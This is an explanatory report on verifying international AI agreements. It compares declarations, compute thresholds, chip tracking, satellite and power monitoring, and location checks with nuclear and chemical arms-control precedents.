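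The inspectors also found gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration, and destroying everything on the list did not settle what was missing from it. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that in 2023, ten years after the first filing, the OPCW still could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete.

The evidence came after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and extensive documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to Syria's declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the find. It had not verified the destruction of any declared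 chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

The declaration may still be incomplete. According to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior said on 24 November that a team had earlier that month identified probable equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria now cooperates and has handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister told reporters that land mines, damaged sites and missing records are still obstacles. Even a willing government may be unable to account fully for what an earlier one concealed.

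### South Africa's records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, but did not disclose that it had built them. The treaty did not require it to report weapons it no longer had. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993.

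Inspectors then had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the uranium. They went through years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant and calculated how much the plant should have produced. They compared the total with what South Africa now held, allowing for losses and waste. South Africa also let them interview staff and visit any site they asked to see, within reason, including former military sites. In the Kalahari desert, they watched workers fill in two shafts drilled for nuclear tests.

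In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that South Africa's inventory was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued. The agency didn't claim proof, and it didn't conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. South Africa had destroyed many documents on bomb design, but it still had the plant's production records, which inspectors needed to account for the uranium. Iraq had also destroyed weapons without inspectors present, but it lacked comparable records, and few governments trusted it. Unlike Iraq, South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed because it was trying to end its isolation.

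An AI developer would need equivalent records, such as logs of which chips ran which jobs and when. It would have to start keeping them before anyone asked for them, since nobody can measure a computation after it has run.

### The American reporting rule of 2023

AI developers have already had to declare large models under domestic law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report how they trained the model, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial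 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies in general "overreaching and harmful".

The order set up no inspectorate, but it also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, which gave the government a second list to compare with the first. A cluster half that size didn't have to be reported, yet running at half speed it could complete 10^26 operations in about 46 days. A developer with its own data centres would also have filed both lists itself. An omission would most likely have come to light through an employee or the company's own publicity.

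The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a better cross-check. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and the company that rents out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. If the developer gave no notice, the chip company would either discover the omission or have to help hide it. But some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own much of their computing power, so they would be confirming their own notices.

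### The European duty to notify

Under the European Union's AI Act, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", although the company can argue otherwise.

The Commission can also designate a model without receiving a notice, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to one that a company failed to report. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scientists have a fair chance of spotting a powerful model that is already on sale, but they would have much less evidence of one that a company trained and kept for internal use. The Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes,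 which are probably the ones a rival government would worry about most.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports.

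Trump called the accord "self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government points out that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that nobody can show such a statement to be false. The accord goes a little further in its closing line, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), where the companies say that they "are committed to doing this".

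The signatories later agreed, on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises are easier to test because they have deadlines. For example, anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is.

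The accord is still a weak basis for detecting an omission, because it doesn't require a company to list its models, training runs or clusters. An auditor who sees only the models a company presents cannot know whether there are others. The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls work, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method.

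### What counts as one model

Spotting an omission requires knowing what belongs on the list. Each missile under New START had its own identifier and could be in only one place, but a developer can copy a model in minutes and may save hundreds of slightly different versions during a single training run. A list of every version would overwhelm the reader, while listing only product names would let the developer decide what to report.

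Compute counts also depend on whether separate stages of training are added together. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further with 3 × 10^25 and releases the result under a new name. Neither stage reaches the American threshold of 10^26 on its own, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. The European rule uses the cumulative total, and the Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model.

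Under those guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. This spares small firms from reporting every minor adjustment, but a hundred firms could each retrain the same model for a different purpose below that threshold without having to notify anyone.

A vague definition can delay a reporting duty for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents to report still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Outsiders also can't tell which filings are missing if they can't read the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August 2026 the US government kept its rulebook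 for the most capable models private.

### Why verifiers still ask for declarations

North Korea's figure of 90 grams was almost certainly false, but it was very useful to the inspectors because it gave them a specific amount, date and source to compare with the dust in the laboratory. If North Korea had declared only that its programme was peaceful, the same samples would not have contradicted the declaration. Syria's first declaration also helped, because inspectors could question its contradictions for years before they had access to the hidden weapons.

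Detail also makes lying harder. In the Bayes example, 95% of cheats could file a clean declaration. If the form required so much detail that only 60% could fill it in without contradicting themselves, a clean declaration would lower the estimated chance that the declarer is cheating from 20% to 13%.

For the reference case, such a form could include the number of chips, the dates and the share of full speed at which the chips ran. Twenty thousand H100s running for 60 days at 40% of full speed perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. A state that listed this hardware and these dates but declared a run of 4 × 10^24 operations would have to explain a tenfold gap. It could also file a cryptographic commitment to its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the logs later. The code would not show that the logs were originally true, but it would keep the state from rewriting them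 without detection after learning what inspectors had found.

A duty to declare also changes what a rival has to prove. A government that discovered a secret training run would only have to show that the run took place and was above the threshold, not that it was dangerous, because failing to declare it would itself be a violation. The UN board warns that self-reporting can't replace outside verification, but still includes self-reporting among the techniques that could come first while engineers develop checks built into chips.

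Declarations can do harm if governments treat them as reassurance, as the Soviet reports show. The arithmetic in the training example covers only the declared chips. To learn whether the state has undeclared ones, a rival needs evidence from another source.

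## Why software is harder to count than weapons, and what stays physical

How much evidence outsiders can gather depends partly on the technology. A satellite can photograph a warship under construction, but not a file of model weights. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why states have managed to limit some military technologies and not others.

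### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how makers develop each version, where users deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, verifiers need better intelligence or closer inspections to catch a violation.

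Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspections of a widely used technology are risky for the host because inspectors may learn about much more than the agreement covers. At a civilian drone factory, for example, they could learn trade secrets and see how many military drones the country could build in a war. An inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learns little about a country's other forces.

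If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". An agreement would need close inspections, and those inspections would reveal too much. They classified 24 weapon technologies, five of them in two separate periods, which gives 29 cases:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | 2 |
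| High | High | 16 | 16, including three where victors imposed limits on defeated states |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Low | High (the dead zone) | 5 | 1, with no verification |

The pattern fits the theory, but the dead zone has only five cases, including motor vehicles. The classification also involved judgement. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores (hard to distinguish, common in industry and rare in armies) but put only biotechnology in the dead zone. Chemical weapons have a treaty with intrusive inspections, so wide civilian use alone doesn't seem to rule out verification.

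Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

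In 1978 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this, and the talks failed.

### A silo, a fermenter, a weights file and a data centre

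Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data and discuss AI only in their conclusion. Their two variables can still be applied to the objects an AI agreement would involve:

| Object | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Outlook for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes, it has no civilian use | Narrowly | Good |
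| Fermenter | Hardly | Widely in industry, rarely in armies | Poor |
| Weights file | No, the same file can serve both | Widely in both | Worst |
| AI data centre | They can see the building but not the purpose of its work | Widely in both | Mixed |

The essay in War on the Rocks places AI computing somewhere between a missile silo and a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large cluster is an industrial installation that needs a lot of power, cooling and networking, but the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

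The rule in the reference case avoids part of this difficulty because it covers every training run above the threshold, whatever its purpose. A verifier has to establish the size of a run but not whether it is military. Inspectors could still learn other secrets. In that respect, a data centre is more like aircraft and ships, which states have limited while restricting inspections or relying on their own intelligence.

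Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic, and reject an "IAEA for AI" in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it to verify limits on it. Instead, they propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring separate hardware or a cryptographic watermark.

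The missile silos show that such choices can work, but a silo is hard to disguise, while a developer can leave out a watermark. A watermark would therefore be another self-declaration, which the cartel's audits could test for correctness but not for completeness.

### What makes a model elusive

A model with a trillion parameters (also called weights) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte, so it fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second network connection, common in data centres, can copy it in under 15 minutes, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

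AI disarmament is hard to prove because models can be copied exactly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors could watch the destruction of each one. An AI developer, however, could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere.

Stored model weights leave almost nothing for inspectors to detect. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. A drive holding model weights emits no radiation and looks the same as one holding any other files. Inspectors in North Korea could analyse dust from the laboratory, but copying a file leaves at most a log entry, which the owner may be able to erase.

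Models and their uses also change. A verifier could identify a banned model by its hash, but altering a single weight produces a different hash, so the verifier would miss a lightly retrained version. A software update can give new abilities overnight to many machines, including drones that an inspector has already examined. And a model that finds flaws in a company's code to repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker, with no change to the model's file.

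Even running one copy of a model takes little equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and two ordinary AI servers contain 16.

### The lesson from cyber weapons

States have never agreed on verifiable limits for cyber weapons, which, like AI, are software. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) explains that nobody can count weapons that their owners can keep regenerating. Even if someone could, the total would be a poor measure of a state's strength, because some work only against a particular system.

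Programmers can write malicious code almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and they would then learn the weaknesses an attacker looks for. A satellite can photograph a missile base from a distance, but a foreign state has to break into a network to monitor it remotely. A government that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell whether it is a compliance check or preparation for an attack. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cyber Arms Control* describes verifying complex software without too much intrusion as an unsolved problem.

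The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* offers nuclear arms control as a more hopeful comparison. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control uranium from the mine onwards, because nothing less seemed able to catch cheats. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and some people predicted that nuclear arms control would never succeed. The superpowers later made progress by limiting missiles and launchers, which satellites could count, and leaving much else unlimited.

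Cyber weapons have no obvious equivalent of the launcher. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* suggests that stockpile limits would not carry over unless Washington and Moscow capped the number of hackers working for their intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to restrict what states do with such technologies, but others can then respond only after the damage is done. AI differs from cyber weapons in that training a leading model takes a large number of specialised chips, which can be counted.

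### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips follows from the size and length of the run:

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose a run takes 10^26 FLOP and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. It uses chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but reach only 40% of that speed in practice (their utilisation). Each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

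Newer chips reduce these numbers. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit format, so about 14,300 of them could do the same work. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 29 megawatts. Switching to an 8-bit format could halve both the number of chips and the power. A state could also spread the run over a year, which would cut the 29 megawatts to about 7.

Computing that draws tens of megawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that outsiders can look for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power one of the most promising areas for verification because developers of the most advanced AI can't do without it.

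### How efficiency shrinks the signal

The run above needs 45 megawatts with the methods of its day. If better algorithms and training data cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of *g* each year, a 90-day run on the same chips would need 45/*g*^*t* megawatts after *t* years. The table also shows when the run would drop below an illustrative limit of 1 megawatt, which is less power than a large hospital may use.

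| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after two years | Power after two years | Years until power is below 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8,000 | 11 MW | 5.5 |
| 3 times | 3,600 | 5 MW | 3.5 |
| 6 times | 890 | 1.3 MW | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 320 | 0.45 MW | 1.7 |
| 20 times | 80 | 0.11 MW | 1.3 |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that all give around 3 or 4 times a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another measures efficiency gains in running models, not training them. That second figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates the gains from the falling prices of models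 that anyone can host.

Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the author combines the results. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

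A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends heavily on a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily do better. This is a good reason to doubt that the 60-fold result measures scientific progress. The objection is less reassuring for a treaty, because negotiators who based a threshold on a wasteful model would set it too high from the start.

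Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He found published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times. Good data is scarce because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top of the tests that researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10 times from direct comparisons between models, but calls that method unreliable. At 10 times a year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^24 after two years, which is the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 3 times a year, the same fall would take a little over four years.

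Someone with a small hidden cluster may benefit less from new methods than a leading laboratory would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, with its own small-scale measurements. At 10^16 operations, the improvement could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Ho warns, however, that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and that the authors extrapolated from there to 10^23.

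Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. That requirement would slow a state that had to invent everything in secret, but it would matter less to one that could read about methods others had already tested.

### Ways around a threshold

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without repeating its training. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the same saving applied to a 10^26 run, training the copy would take about 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts. Today's models may not compress as well. But a state could distil a rival's commercial model by sending it many questions, without paying for the original training run.

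A more capable model doesn't always need a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A rule that tracked only the largest runs would have flagged GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

Distributed training hides the size of a run by splitting it between sites. Twenty sites could share the 45-megawatt run at a little over 2 megawatts each. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates at every step. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, an update is about 2 terabytes, which is hard to send over long distances at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for hundreds of steps, and in tests on small models it cut communication about 500-fold. The split run is still above the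 compute threshold and needs all 32,000 chips, so a verifier could notice it by tracking chips, but would miss it by looking only for very large buildings.

Heavier inference doesn't add to the training count, but it does require chips. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. If a trillion-parameter model uses all its parameters and reasons for 10,000 tokens, one answer takes 2 × 10^16 operations, or 50 seconds on one of the chips above. A million such answers a day would occupy about 580 chips. An agreement that counts chips would cover this work, but a state that needed only a few hundred answers could get them from a single server.

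### Whether compute is enough

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of chip-based verification would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, for instance, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The preparation would be substantial, since engineers would have to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, and states would need to start with a limited system that they could expand. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is also optimistic that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

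The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls applying arms control to AI a "category error". It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that states can count and cap, and that the real contest is over compute, chip factories and talent. This is a strong objection to counting models but a weaker one to counting chips, because compute and chip factories are physical.

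Vaynman and Volpe go further and say that AI development lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls, but its success is better evidence that a developer can do more with fewer chips. The essay in War on the Rocks describes the chip supply chain as concentrated and often brittle. That seems more accurate for the largest training runs, since only a few factories can make the most advanced chips.

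Both sides could be right, since Baker mainly asks whether outsiders can verify how much computing took place, while the critics doubt that the amount of computing is a good enough measure of danger. The usefulness of a compute threshold also depends on the agreement's purpose. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the biggest runs have become easier to see even as the cost of reproducing an older model's abilities has fallen. A compute threshold is therefore better suited to giving warning of the next leading model than to stopping the spread of the last one's abilities.

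Baker recommends updating thresholds as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 within four years to cover models of the same capability. A 90-day training run of that size needs only about 400 chips, so the rule would apply to many more companies and universities, and a state could hide an undeclared run in a fairly ordinary building.

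## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

A government that suspects a rival of hiding AI chips can look for the building that houses them, the electricity they use, gaps in the records of where chips went, or people who know about them. It first has to decide how small a violation it wants to catch, and how quickly.

### Setting a detection goal

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. "Timely detection" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows three months for material still inside used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs more work.

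The AI equivalent would be enough chips for a forbidden training run, and the time they need to finish it. By the chip-count formula used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 413,000 chip-weeks on H100s working at 40% of full speed. A state could use many chips briefly or fewer for longer:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 weeks | 7 hours |
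| 32,000 | 13 weeks | 22 hours |
| 10,000 | 41 weeks | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 79 years | 41 weeks |

If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a reasonable goal might be to find 32,000 hidden chips within 13 weeks. At 10^24 FLOP, it might be 1,000 chips within four weeks. Governments have not agreed on any such figure. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest of the four, by Scher and colleagues, would also monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more.

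Critics have long argued that the IAEA's quantities are too high, because a skilled designer needs less plutonium. Any figure for AI would have the same weakness and would go out of date as algorithms improve. But a verifier would often have more time than the table suggests, since a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build and the search can start during construction.

### Satellite and thermal images

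A satellite image of a data centre shows its size, power lines and cooling equipment. Analysts estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that the electrical power of the computers and how many chips it could run. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses this method for a site in Nebraska, along with regulatory filings and assumptions about which chips Google had available. It estimates 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent measures a chip by its peak speed in 8-bit calculations relative to an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.) The image can't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

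How easy an undeclared data centre is to find depends mostly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior.

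Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. This is a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than searching a country for one. If analysts screened 20,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 200 false leads to check.

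Infrared images add evidence of heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider this evidence particularly promising because a computing site can't easily avoid producing heat. Power lines are another clue. Scher and colleagues argue that even publicly available images show the lines that supply comparable industrial sites, and that burying lines would be slow and visible work. They conclude that few if any large data centres now run on buried lines.

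None of this requires permission from the country being photographed, and some arms-control treaties forbid parties to interfere with it. But most of the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. That range includes the 32,000 chips in the example goal, so images alone would not meet it.

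### Electricity and construction records

Data centres draw much the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. An analyst with the utility's records can search for large, steady loads and estimate how much computing each could support. Ten megawatts could power and cool about 7,100 H100s, which could perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With B200s, the same electricity would be enough for about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the analyst also needs to know which chips are inside.

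Other businesses have electrical loads similar to those of data centres. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hidden site near the lower threshold is also one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A rival government normally needs a utility's cooperation to obtain its records, although spies might get them without it.

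Building permits, company filings and supply contracts can give a data centre's address, owner and planned capacity. Epoch AI, looking only for the largest sites, combined such records with satellite images to locate data centres containing about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. A secret government project would leave even fewer public records.

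### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking mainly chips, with data centres as a supplement, because a training run split between sites still needs the chips and few companies can make them. The method resembles the nuclear bookkeeping described earlier:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips located

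Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which put world production so far at about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Nobody publishes a good estimate of how many have been scrapped, so the table leaves that out. The last column shows each amount divided by 32,000, the number of H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

| | H100-equivalents | Number of such runs |
|---|---|---|
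| Produced | 20.2 million | 631 |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has located | 3.0 million | 95 |
| Not publicly located | 17.2 million | 537 |
| Not traced to a named company | 4.5 million | 140 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rough guess at what further tracing would leave | 1 million | 31 |

Most of the 17.2 million are not secret, and a company's records would show where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the last figure as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit seems too low, because a verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. If a company works closely with its government, some of the chips it openly bought could be at an undeclared site.

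The total is also uncertain. Nvidia doesn't consistently report how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI infers the numbers by dividing the company's revenue among chip types and using estimated prices. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips, which lowered its estimate of the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is equal to 31 significant quantities. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem on a smaller scale. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so they also rely on seals and cameras.

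A treaty could reduce the error considerably by making factories report every chip by serial number. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply that memory in large quantities, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Verifiers could compare these companies' records. For example, an H100 contains five stacks of memory, so if the memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packager reported 900,000 finished chips, the memory for about 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for.

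Tracking new chips would not find those already sold, but the older chips would gradually become a smaller share of total computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes for Google. If sales kept growing at that rate and every new chip were tracked, today's stock would be about a sixth of the total in two years, though still enough for hundreds of the runs in the table.

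### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The best evidence of how many chips can go missing comes from American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the diversions described in indictments and press investigations and finds nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's computing power.

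Customs records can also help investigators find undeclared chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a mismatch is useful because the two governments kept their records separately, but it can also arise when they classify or value goods differently.

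Suppose China joined the reference agreement and declared only the chips it had bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI's figures put these at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. American officials would expect a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million. The gap would be enough for 9 to 50 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and the officials could not easily tell whether it came from hidden chips or from errors in their own estimate. China could close much of the gap by declaring its smuggled chips, since breaking American export law would not breach the agreement. But it might hesitate, because the declaration could help the United States identify the smugglers.

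Chips made in China's own factories are harder to verify. A verifier can compare declarations of chips made in Taiwan with a foreign company's records, but production figures for Huawei chips made in China come from the state under suspicion, unless inspectors can enter the factory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could remain near 1% through 2028. But for every million H100-equivalents Nvidia produces, even 4% is 40,000, which is more than a significant quantity. Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, so a treaty that depended only on foreign suppliers' records would become less reliable each year.

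### Checking a chip's location

A factory record shows where a chip was sent, but smugglers usually divert chips after that point. They often import the chips legally into a third country through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them on, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A location check tests whether a delivered chip is still roughly where it should be.

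To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 4 milliseconds, the message has gone at most 400 kilometres each way, so the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested.

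Using several servers narrows down the chip's location without revealing the exact building, which may make the method more acceptable than an inspection. But it depends on the secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips probably can't protect their keys against a well-resourced state. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or stolen. A location check also can't identify the chip's user, who may be renting it from another country.

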